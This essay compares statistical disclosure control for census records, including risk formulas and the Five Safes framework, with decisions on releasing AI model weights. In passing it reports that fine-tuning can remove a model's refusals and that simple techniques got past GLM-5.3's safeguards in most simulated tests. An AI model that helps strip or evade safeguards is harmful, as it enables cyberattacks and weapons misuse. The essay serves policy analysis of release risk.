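# What statistical disclosure control can teach decisions about releasing AI model weights

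## Two release decisions: confidential records and model weights

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods and rules that data holders use to release statistics or records without revealing facts about identifiable people. National statistical offices developed it over decades because their duty to give the public detailed figures conflicts with their duty of confidentiality to the people and firms who answer their surveys. Developers of large AI models face a similar choice. A developer can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's code, let anyone run and modify the model. It can instead share the weights only with approved recipients, or keep them and offer the model as a service over the internet. In both fields, the holder decides who gets access, in what form and on what conditions, and cannot recall a copy once it is public. Statistical offices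 have made this decision many times, sometimes badly, and AI developers can learn from that record, though how much they can learn depends on how closely a model resembles a census file.

### One census record

Suppose Teresa Rojas fills in a census form. She is 52, widowed and a vet. She was born in Chile, lives in a rural district of 4,000 people, earns 38,000 a year and has epilepsy. The census office stores her answers as one row in a file with a row for every person counted. Statisticians call such a file microdata, whether the rows stand for people, households or firms. The European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes microdata as the form from which statistical offices derive all their other outputs, and increasingly as an output in its own right. Researchers want the rows because they can then cross any variable with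 any other, while a printed table shows only the combinations its compilers chose.

Before letting anyone see the file, the office deletes names and addresses. These are direct identifiers, meaning that each could pick out one person on its own. The rest of the row remains, so a neighbour who searches the file for a widowed, Chilean-born vet in that district finds a single match and learns what Rojas earns and that she has epilepsy. Tying a known person to a record that holds confidential information is called identity disclosure.

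The neighbour needed no special skill, only a few facts that many local people know. Statisticians call such facts indirect identifiers. *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework* (Elliot, Mackey and O'Hara, 2020), a British guide to preparing data for sharing, gives the example of "sixteen years old" and "widowed". Neither fact identifies anyone on its own, but the combination is so rare that a reader who knows such a person may recognise the record at once. A microdata record can hold hundreds of facts, so rare combinations are easy to find. sdcTools' *Microdata*, the online version of the handbook's chapter on such files, warns that researchers can also recognise a unit by accident, without looking for anyone. They could easily do so with the largest car manufacturer in a survey of firms.

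Attribute disclosure, by contrast, can happen without anyone finding the right row. Suppose the office makes the file coarser, so that age becomes "50 to 59", birthplace becomes "abroad", and "vet" becomes "animal health". Four women in the district now fit what the neighbour knows, and the neighbour cannot tell which row belongs to Rojas. But if all four rows show an income below 40,000, the neighbour still learns that Rojas earns less than that. A published table can reveal the same fact if an empty cell shows that nobody in her group earns 40,000 or more. The office therefore has to check both the size of each group and what its members have in common.

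If the census shows that rural vets earn less than city vets, anyone who knows Rojas's job can make a better guess at her income, even if her own form was never counted. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's guidance on types of disclosure calls this inferential disclosure and notes that disclosure control techniques are not meant to prevent it. They could hardly do so, since people collect statistics to learn about patterns like this.

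### What a holder of weights can do

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Its weights are numbers that determine the output, and training sets their values by running the model through a very large number of examples, according to a 2024 report on openly available models by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. A set of weights is stored as a large file. The set that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

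Most people use models without handling such a file. They send a request through a website or an API, which lets one program call another, and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. The developer sees the request and can filter both requests and answers, close an account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model.

Someone who holds the weights does not depend on those servers. Holders can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behavior, including to remove its refusals of harmful requests. They can also compress it, remove parts, merge it with other models and pass on the result. NTIA points out that all this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is an ordinary example.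 QuantTrio, which is not part of Moonshot, stored most of Kimi K3's numbers at lower precision, so that the model fits on one server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, and put the compressed copy online. Such a server is still far beyond a household budget. Anyone may download the largest open models, but running them requires powerful hardware, whether owned or rented.

Some of the differences between API users and people who have the weights are only of degree. API users can also get around a model's safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. But a developer that hosts the model can still notice misuse and respond to it, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

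AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several good reasons to want a model's weights. A hospital or a bank can use the model without sending its data to the provider, and the provider cannot alter or retire that copy. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, is impossible without the weights. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, it said customers had asked to run models on their own hardware or to customise them with their own data.

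### The corresponding forms of release

Developers have four main options.

- **Open-weight release** puts the weights online for anyone to download. It is narrower than open source, a term that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps for models whose makers also publish the training data and code.
- **Gated weights** go only to approved recipients, usually under a licence.
- **Vetted hosted access** keeps the weights on the developer's servers but relaxes restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
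- **API-only release** offers the hosted model to customers in general.

Gating model weights requires the developer to choose who receives them and the recipients not to share them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights had leaked online by early March. A licence alone does not gate weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 asked very large commercial users to display the model's name, but anyone could download the weights.

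Statistical offices have a comparable range of release options. A public-use file is open to everybody, so its only protection is what the office removed or altered beforehand. A research-use file holds more detail and goes out under a licence or access agreement. For records too detailed to send out, offices set up research data centres, supervised rooms where approved researchers work on the office's computers and take away only results that staff have checked. Many offices now offer the same arrangement over a secure connection that sends only images to the researcher's screen. In remote execution, the researcher never opens the file. They write an analysis script, and the office runs it and checks the output before returning it.

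| Records | Weights | Who holds the copy | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-use file | Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody. The publisher can take down its own link, but existing copies remain |
| Licensed research file | Gated weights | The publisher and each approved recipient | The publisher can end the licence, but has to trust recipients to delete their copies |
| Secure laboratory (research data centre) | Work on weights that the user cannot remove, such as an audit on the developer's machines | The office or the developer | The office or the developer, by ending access |
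| Remote query system | API, with or without vetting of users | The office or the developer | The office or the developer, by refusing further requests |

In the top two rows, the publisher gives out a copy and from then on relies on law and good faith. In the bottom two, it can still withdraw access, although it cannot take back results or answers that users already have. To help choose among these forms, statistical offices often use the Five Safes, a framework for judging access by projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

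The pairs do not match equally well. Secure laboratories are routine for records, and Hundepool and colleagues list centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany and Denmark, among others. The counterpart for weights is much less developed. The closest equivalent is the full-access audit, in which outside examiners may modify the model as well as query it. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks such audits as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights.

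The two kinds of access in the bottom row differ in who can use them. Statistical offices reserve remote execution for researchers at selected institutions, who sign strict contracts, and an office may bar a whole institution if one of its researchers breaks the rules. A commercial API is open to almost any paying customer. Vetted hosted access therefore resembles remote execution more closely than an ordinary API does. An ordinary API has no close equivalent among the ways of accessing detailed records.

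The two decisions also differ in what is released. A statistical office makes a separate file for each audience, with less detail for the public than for licensed researchers, and keeps the full version to itself. A developer can release the same complete model first through an API and later as downloadable weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted the same day. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during the twelve days before it released the weights as promised, but not afterward.

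### Exposing facts and supplying abilities

A harmful release of microdata hurts people whose records are in the file. For example, a woman answers the census on a promise of confidentiality, and her neighbour later learns from the file that she has epilepsy. The statistical office could have checked the file for records that stood out before releasing it. Releasing model weights usually puts people at risk who have no connection with the model. A criminal might use the model to break into the network of a company that never appeared in the training data, so the developer would have had no record of the company to inspect or delete. The criminal can also use the ability gained from the model against any number of other targets.

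This changes how much a publisher can achieve by editing what it releases. A researcher studying rural incomes doesn't need to know which row belongs to Rojas, so the office can blur her row and keep much of the pattern the researcher wants. Blurring makes the data less accurate, and the skill lies in keeping that loss small. With model weights, the capability that users want is often the same one the publisher would want to withhold. A model that can find software flaws works equally well for an engineer who will repair them and a thief who will exploit them.

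Disclosure control deliberately allows some inferences, because a statistical office counts general knowledge as the benefit of a release and facts about individuals as the danger. For a developer worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons, general knowledge and the skill to apply it are the danger. Methods that control who gets access and on what terms are therefore more likely to carry over to weights than methods that statisticians designed to protect individuals by altering the data. Further training adds another difficulty, since a recipient can give a model abilities that it lacked when it was released.

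### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December 2026, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that an American ban would only leave the field to them.

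Two opposite release decisions in 2026 show why the choice is urgent. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged its abilities to be similarly strong, and in their simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They also acknowledged that it can help defenders. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders about four months before a model with comparable abilities was openly available.

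Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in its assessment. There are financial interests on both sides of the wider debate. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. The summary also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

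There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in one set of attack-building tests GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview had 56 successes. Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert takes this as a point against banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month without attributed attacks is weak evidence that the model has caused no harm, because an attacker who runs it on private hardware leaves no trace in Z.ai's logs, and investigators may never learn which model, if any, helped with a given break-in.

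## Measuring risk from the release and its surroundings

Since a publisher cannot recall a release, it has to judge the risk beforehand. Statistical offices often start from a formula that dates from the debate over whether Britain should publish a sample of records from its 1991 census. Marsh, Skinner and colleagues (1991), in *The Case for Samples of Anonymized Records from the 1991 Census*, split the risk into two parts:

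Pr(identification) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(identification given attempt)

Pr stands for probability. An intruder, someone who tries to learn about a particular person from released data, has to make an attempt and succeed. An office can lower both probabilities, for instance by threatening a penalty to discourage attempts and by using coarser categories to make them more likely to fail.

### Finding one person in a census sample

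Suppose the neighbour looks for Teresa Rojas in a published sample that contains 2% of the population. Marsh and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of four conditions, all of which must hold before the neighbour can be sure of having found her. About ten years later Dale and Elliot, in *Proposals for 2001 SARs*, repeated the calculation with better data. (SARs are samples of anonymised records, the files that Britain did eventually release.)

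| Condition | 1991 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rojas is in the sample | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nobody else in her area shares the characteristics that the neighbour knows | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| The file describes her exactly as the neighbour would | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| The neighbour can confirm that nobody else fits | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All four together | 2.4 in 10 million | 1.7 in 10 million |

Some of these factors rest on much better evidence than others. The office knows the first exactly, since it chose the sample size. For the second, Marsh and colleagues had to use figures from Tuscany, while Dale and Elliot could count unique people in the British census. The third fell because people turned out to be hard to match. Census forms contain mistakes, two surveys often describe the same person differently, and people marry, move and change jobs before a file comes out.

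The fourth factor is a guess. Marsh and colleagues thought its true value was zero and used 0.001 only because they needed a nonzero number to multiply by. Without this factor, the later estimate rises a thousandfold, to 1.7 in 10,000. Dale and Elliot concede that an intruder might be able to damage the census without confirming a match.

The formula is more reliable when an office uses it to compare possible releases, because the guess about the last factor then affects every option equally. Dale and Elliot considered enlarging the sample from 2% to 3% and lowering the minimum population of each published area from 120,000 to 60,000. Together these changes would raise the risk from 1.7 to 3.6 in 10 million. The risk would roughly double whatever the true value of the last factor.

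Both estimates also assume that somebody makes an attempt. According to *Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios* (Elliot, Mackey and Purdam, 2011), nobody had built the probability of an attempt into such models, so data holders tended to set it cautiously at 1. The paper takes a first step towards a better approach by scoring how much effort an intruder would need to obtain outside information. For example, a register that is available only online (2 points), returns one name per search (3 points) and is free (1 point) scores 6, which is in the middle band. The score measures how hard an attempt would be, but not how many people would want to make one.

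### How often a match is right

An intruder who cannot confirm a match may act on it anyway. Skinner and Elliot (2002), in *A measure of disclosure risk for microdata*, therefore asked how often a match is correct when exactly one record in the file fits the person the intruder has in mind. Their estimate is

π u / (π u + (1 − π) p)

Here π is the sampling fraction, u is the number of records that are unique in the sample, and p is the number of records that come in matching pairs. (The published formula counts the pairs and multiplies by two, which gives the same result.)

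Suppose a 2% sample contains 10,000 unique records and 4,000 records in pairs. A simulation removes each person's record in turn, puts it back with a probability of 2% (the chance that any given person is in the sample), and then searches the file for that person. On average, 200 of the unique records go back, and each of those searches finds the right person. Of the paired records, 3,920 stay out, and each of those searches finds only the other record in the pair, which belongs to someone else. The remaining searches find either nothing or two records. The intruder therefore gets 4,120 unique matches, of which 200, or about 4.9%, are correct.

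An office can compute this estimate from the sample alone, without knowing how many people in the population share each combination of characteristics. Skinner and Elliot tested it on 1991 census records for about 450,000 people in one part of Britain. In 2% samples, between 4.1% and 4.6% of unique matches were correct, and the estimate was off by no more than a tenth of a percentage point on average. They suggest that an office might require the estimate to stay below a limit, such as 10%.

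A single figure for a whole file can still mislead, because it averages over ordinary and unusual people. Someone as distinctive as Rojas is at more risk than the average unique record. Dale and Elliot give the example of widowed 16-year-olds, who are likely to remain unique however large the published area. The estimate can also be badly wrong when a survey samples whole households and the identifying facts describe the household, because twins then enter the sample together.

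The estimate also assumes that the intruder's information agrees exactly with the file. Dale and Elliot checked how much this matters by matching a large government survey against the census sample on 18 characteristics. For one month's interviews, 219 survey records matched exactly one census record. The statistical office, which knew who everyone was, found that 6 of the 219 matches (2.7%) were correct. A simulation of the same kind had predicted 8.8%. An outsider would have had no way to tell which 6 were correct. Offices now run such trials more systematically, as the section on intruder tests describes.

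### Data and their environment

The results so far depend on what the intruder knows, what other files exist and who can check a match, and none of this is in the data. Elliot, O'Hara and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Functional Anonymisation* that nobody can tell whether data are anonymous by looking at the data alone, because anonymity depends on the relationship between the data and their environment. In *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework*, Elliot and colleagues compare an office that ignores the environment to someone who installs flood defences without knowing whether the house is on the Mississippi flood plain or in the Atacama Desert.

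*Provenance, Anonymisation and Data Environments* (Jarwar, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes a data environment by four features: other data, agents, infrastructure and governance. Rojas's row is fairly safe in a supervised research centre. The computers there hold no local directory to match against, the approved researchers have probably never heard of her, the infrastructure stops anyone from copying the file, and breaking the rules carries a penalty. On a public website, the neighbour could access the same row.

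An office can therefore reduce risk by changing the surroundings without changing the data. But the surroundings also change on their own. New registers appear and linking software improves, so a file that was safe when released may be unsafe a few years later. For this reason, *Functional Anonymisation* rejects "release and forget", the practice of publishing data and taking no further interest in them.

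The surroundings also include easier ways to do the same harm. An intruder who can learn Rojas's income more easily elsewhere has little reason to attack the census file, so an attempt is less likely. Dale and Elliot similarly argue that people who want to discredit the census could do it more simply by infiltrating the fieldwork than by spending months matching records.

### The surroundings of a set of weights

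Each of the four features has a counterpart for an AI model. The counterpart of **other data** is whatever a user can connect to the model, such as documents, software and other models. A developer may remove dangerous material from the training data, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can still give the model the same material through a search tool. Testing the model alone would miss this, much as inspecting the census file alone would miss the local directory.

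**Infrastructure** determines who can run a model that anyone may download. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish making a model available from making it accessible. Access in their sense depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and software) and utility (for example, whether the model works in the user's language). They estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight Nvidia chips costing about $200,000, and that the chips for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000.

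These costs are a weak barrier to a determined person, who can rent the hardware instead. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a small DeepSeek model made this way runs on a personal computer. A hosted model with an easy-to-use chat window may even be more accessible than a set of weights to a criminal with few computer skills. The category of release is therefore only a rough guide to who ends up using the model.

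The comparison is weakest on **governance**. Users of the 1991 census samples had to register and make a legally binding promise not to identify anyone. A licence for open weights can forbid harmful uses, but the developer usually cannot tell who breaks it. Any remaining control lies with other companies, such as those that host modified versions.

**Agents** are the people who might misuse the model. Tse and colleagues divide them into ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can modify a model on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with about as much money and expertise as an AI developer. These groups help one another. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it. Statistical offices have less of this problem, because identifying Rojas does not make the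 next person in the file much easier to find.

Developers are often vague about which agents they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The startup Magic described an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

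Zhang proposes that developers state six attributes of the assumed attacker before they start testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. These assumptions can determine a test's result. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 2% of independent tries. An attacker who can make 5 tries has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while one who can make 100 has about an 87% chance. Reporting only the 2% rate would describe neither attacker's chances well.

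### What one release adds

Most of what an attacker could do with a new model may already be possible without it. Developers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases societal risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For one type of actor, the calculation resembles the census formula:

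extra successes = number who try × (chance of success with the new model − chance with existing tools)

Adding up the types gives the total, just as an appendix to *Functional Anonymisation* adds up expected identifications over everyone with access to a dataset.

Suppose 200 people attempt an attack, and a new model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes rises from 2 to 6, so the release adds 4. Suppose also that ten expert teams would each succeed 40% of the time with or without the model. They account for another 4 expected successes but add nothing to the marginal risk. If existing tools had already given the 200 people a 2.8% chance, the expected number would have been 5.6 before the release, and the new model would have added only 0.4.

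The release may also change how many people try. *Functional Anonymisation* treats an intruder's decision to attempt an attack as depending on how likely it seems to succeed, and the same reasoning applies here. If better odds led 50 more people to try, there would be 250 attempts with a 3% success rate, or 7.5 successes. The release would then have added 5.5 successes to the original 2.

Small increases in risk can add up, so even an addition of 0.4 may matter. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, the total increase is 2 percentage points.

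| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Successes added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Tenth | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Each developer can truthfully report that its release adds 0.4, yet the ten releases together add 4, as many as the single large release did. Each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in general terms that small increases in marginal risk can build up this way.

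One remedy would be to add a second baseline, fixed at some past date. The tenth developer would then report that its model adds 0.4 compared with current tools and 4 compared with the tools of, say, two years earlier. The developer could use the first figure to estimate how much harm it would prevent by withholding the model, leaving aside what rivals might release instead, which a later section covers. A government could use the second to judge how much risk the whole series of releases has created, and whether to pay for better defences or set rules for every developer.

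### Choosing what to compare with

The result also depends on which existing tools the baseline includes. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers compared the models with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with closed ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) especially emphasized this comparison because a developer can do little to manage weights after releasing them. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge.

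That small difference in scores may understate what the release adds, because a developer can still police the use of a hosted model. Someone planning a biological attack could not necessarily have obtained everything the closed model could provide. A baseline should therefore count what an attacker can get from a hosted model with its safeguards working, which will usually be less than its test score implies.

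Experiments with people have the same difficulty. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices access to several leading language models and limited a similar group to internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. This is good evidence that access to language models helps novices answer such questions. But the trial doesn't measure what one more model would add, because the comparison group had none. A novice who correctly answers a question about a laboratory procedure may also still be unable to carry it out.

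### How far the calculation transfers

The census team could check most of its factors by counting. A census lists nearly everyone, so an office can count the people who share Rojas's characteristics and look up the true identity behind a match. Nobody has a comparable list of people who would use an AI model to attack a hospital. If a model raises each attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, it causes on average 0.4 extra successes if there are 20 attackers, and 40 if there are 2,000. Better testing of the model would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is in the number of attackers.

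The statisticians' cautious assumption that an attempt is certain does not help much either. It works for the census because the risk remains tiny even if somebody does try. If a million people download a model, assuming that all of them will attempt an attack would rule out almost any useful release. A developer could instead assume that very few will try, but that assumption would then determine the risk estimate.

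The second half of Marsh and colleagues' formula transfers better to model weights, since a developer can test how often a given kind of attacker succeeds. But such testing is becoming harder for the most capable models. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

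The harm from a success is also harder to estimate for AI misuse than for a data release. Identifying Rojas hurts one person, and the office has some idea of what the file reveals. *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework* separates the likelihood of a breach from its impact. It calls a risk negligible if a reasonable person would ignore it, as people ignore the risk of being hit by a meteor. For AI misuse, one success could mean a stolen password or the release of a dangerous pathogen. An additional 0.4 successes might be tolerable for password theft but would be appalling for the release of a pathogen. Developers need separate estimates for separate kinds of harm, but there are hardly any past cases on which to base estimates for the worst kinds.

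Time also affects the two risks differently. Census records become less useful to an intruder as people's lives change. About one British adult in ten, for example, moved house between 1991 and 1992. Model weights don't change, but hardware gets cheaper and other people build better tools to use with them. The same model may therefore become more dangerous, even as newer models make it look less impressive.

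The lack of known incidents does not fill these gaps. Dale and Elliot knew of no attempt to identify anyone in the 1991 samples or in similar files abroad, but they also had the matching experiment, which showed how an attempt would probably turn out. Without such evidence, as with GLM-5.3, a lack of known incidents proves little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models in general. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

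### How a 2026 framework handles the uncertainty

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a recent attempt to make release decisions without reliable numbers. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced it jointly. Its approach is close to functional anonymisation, but its four dimensions are different: the deployment environment, the threat source, the enabling capability and societal resilience. The first three determine how much danger a release creates. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through good network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

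A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula. That seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about the number of attackers, but it means two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The judgement places a model in one of three zones. The developer can publish the weights in the green zone, should restrict access or release in stages in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release in the red zone.

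The framework sets stricter thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. A developer of open weights should judge what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning may remove the safeguards. The amount of checking depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures.

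This last rule brings back the moving baseline. If closed models improve quickly, an open model that would have needed standard tests in January may need only light ones in December, although it would help an attacker just as much. Two other parts of the framework limit this effect. Its red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, so they do not move when competitors improve, and developers following the framework periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the proper threshold for release.

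Resilience is a useful addition because open weights can help defenders as well as attackers, whereas publishing a census file does not make anyone harder to identify. But resilience varies between countries, and a developer cannot publish weights in only some of them. A model may be safe enough for a country with strong network security but too dangerous for one where hospitals run old software.

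Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai has an interest in this account of its own product, and the model's safeguards often failed in Anthropic's tests. In the framework, Tse and colleagues warn that a few harmful training examples can undo safety training and that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They therefore ask developers to report the remaining risk of an open-weight model with a wider margin of uncertainty than for a model on their own servers.

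## The Five Safes as a structure for a release decision

An office that has estimated the risk of a release still has to decide whom to let in, where they will work and how much detail to show them. Many offices organise that decision with the Five Safes. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the framework to early 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal for a centre where academics could analyse confidential records. The proposal came with a list of four things to control: projects, people, settings and outputs. The office later added a fifth item, data, so that the list also covered files it published openly. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton) credits the name to an unknown New Zealander who typed the phrase into a search engine in 2013.

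### Five questions about one study

Suppose a medical researcher wants to use the census file to find out how epilepsy affects earnings in rural areas. The researcher needs Teresa Rojas's row, among others. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* attaches a question to each item on the list, and the office would ask all five about this study.

| Item | Question | Applied to the epilepsy study |
|---|---|---|
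| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Is the study lawful, and will the public benefit? |
| People | Can the office trust the researchers? | Does the researcher know how to handle confidential records? |
| Settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Could the researcher copy the file, or look up names while working on it? |
| Data | Does the file itself carry a disclosure risk? | Does the study need Rojas's exact age and occupation, or would broad groups do? |
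| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Does any published table have a cell that contains only Rojas? |

The office should first answer each question separately. When it considers whether the epilepsy study is a proper use of census records, it assumes that it can find a suitable room and train the researcher. To show why, Desai and colleagues imagine an official who says that the answer depends on the facility. The official has added a question about computers without settling whether the study is right in principle. Answering the questions separately also stops specialists from pulling the discussion towards their own subject. In Ritchie's experience, statisticians want to talk about protecting the data, and IT staff want to specify the equipment before anyone has agreed what it is for.

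The office then considers the five answers together. If it approves of the study and trusts the researcher but has no secure room, it cannot offer the full file. The purpose is still legitimate, so the office can look for another arrangement.

"Safe" is a matter of degree here, and weak control over one of the five may be acceptable if control over the others is strong. Desai and colleagues compare this to how a Michelin-starred restaurant and a kebab van can both provide a good meal, though they differ in price, quality and speed. They also borrow a comparison with a graphic equaliser, whose sliders a listener adjusts until the sound is right.

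A control may be missing altogether. An office that publishes a file on the internet cannot check what people do with it. Ritchie advises the office to keep "projects" on the list and record that it has no control over them, so that everyone can see which risks the office has accepted.

### Why changes to the data come last

Desai and colleagues describe their order of work as "users first; statistics last". The office starts by finding out what researchers need and what they will put up with. Some will accept a long application in return for detailed records, while others want simple figures with no formalities. Their answers largely determine the projects, people and settings. Finally, the office decides how much detail to remove, taking out only as much as is still necessary given the other controls.

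The controls come in this order because vetting, training and secure rooms take money and time but let the research go ahead, while altering the data can rule out some research altogether. If the office merges Rojas's district with three others, nobody can study the district on its own, however trustworthy they are. Altering the data does have a financial advantage, because the office pays once to prepare a public file and each further user costs almost nothing, whereas a secure facility has running costs for as long as people use it.

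British law follows a similar order. Green and Ritchie note that the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, and in effect left the detail of the data to be adjusted afterwards. But they regard the order as a suggestion. Sometimes the detail in the data is fixed in advance, and the other controls must adapt.

### The default-open attitude

The Five Safes framework does not specify how much risk an office should accept. Ritchie and several colleagues pair it with an attitude they call default-open. According to *Principles and Attitudes*, a page on the framework's website, a default-open office grants access unless it cannot find a safe way to do so, whereas a default-closed office refuses access until someone shows that it is safe.

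Ritchie (2014), in *Access to Sensitive Data*, argues that the two rules, which in theory should lead to the same decisions, lead to different ones in practice because people feel losses more strongly than gains. An official who starts from full access sees each restriction as a loss of useful research, and will probably release more than one who starts from no access and sees each release as a loss of security.

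Ritchie gives an example from the British statistical office in 2003. Lawyers had advised the office that only government employees could see confidential business records, which seemed to rule out academics. Then somebody asked whether academics could become civil servants for the length of their research. The lawyers said yes, and the office took the academics on by secondment.

Ritchie's *Can a change in attitudes improve effective access to administrative data* reports an exercise in which between 80% and 90% of people who work with public data preferred default-open to default-closed. The same proportion said that their organisation was default-closed. Incentives help to explain the gap. The public may blame an office if a licensed researcher loses a file it supplied, but hardly anyone notices the research that the public loses if the office never releases the file.

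Altering data heavily can also fail to protect it. Ritchie describes a European business survey whose research file had been altered so much that people thought it fit only for teaching, yet the alterations had not dealt with known security risks. A redesign dealt with those risks while changing the data much less.

Some people now want to move all individual-level research records into secure environments because they fear that new technology could undo the protection in licensed files. In *Defending the Data Access Spectrum*, Welpton, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) reply that researchers use the UK Data Service's licensed files far more than its secure facility, and that the files reach students and overseas researchers who cannot use the facility.

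Much of this evidence comes from people who helped build the systems they recommend, and most of it concerns researchers an office has approved. Breaches in that group are mostly mistakes, followed by researchers ignoring rules they found inconvenient. Desai and colleagues regard hostile use as a serious consideration only when an office puts data on the internet without restrictions, which is also how developers release open weights.

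### The same questions about a model

A developer can ask itself five corresponding questions before releasing a model.

| Item | Question about a model |
|---|---|
| Projects | What will people use the model for, and does the benefit justify the risk? |
| People | Who will be able to use or hold it, and has anyone checked them? |
| Settings | Where will it run, and can anyone there notice misuse and stop it? |
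| Data (here, the model itself) | What is the most dangerous thing the model can do, including after fine-tuning? |
| Outputs | Does anyone check what the model produces before somebody acts on it? |

The question about data changes most, from who might be recognisable in a census file to what a model can do. Outputs differ too, because staff have time to read the few tables a researcher takes out of a secure room, whereas a hosted model may answer millions of requests a day. When the model works as an agent, its output may be an action that has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. Green and Ritchie, who limit their paper to research uses of data, mention a debate about whether AI systems belong under people, settings or outputs.

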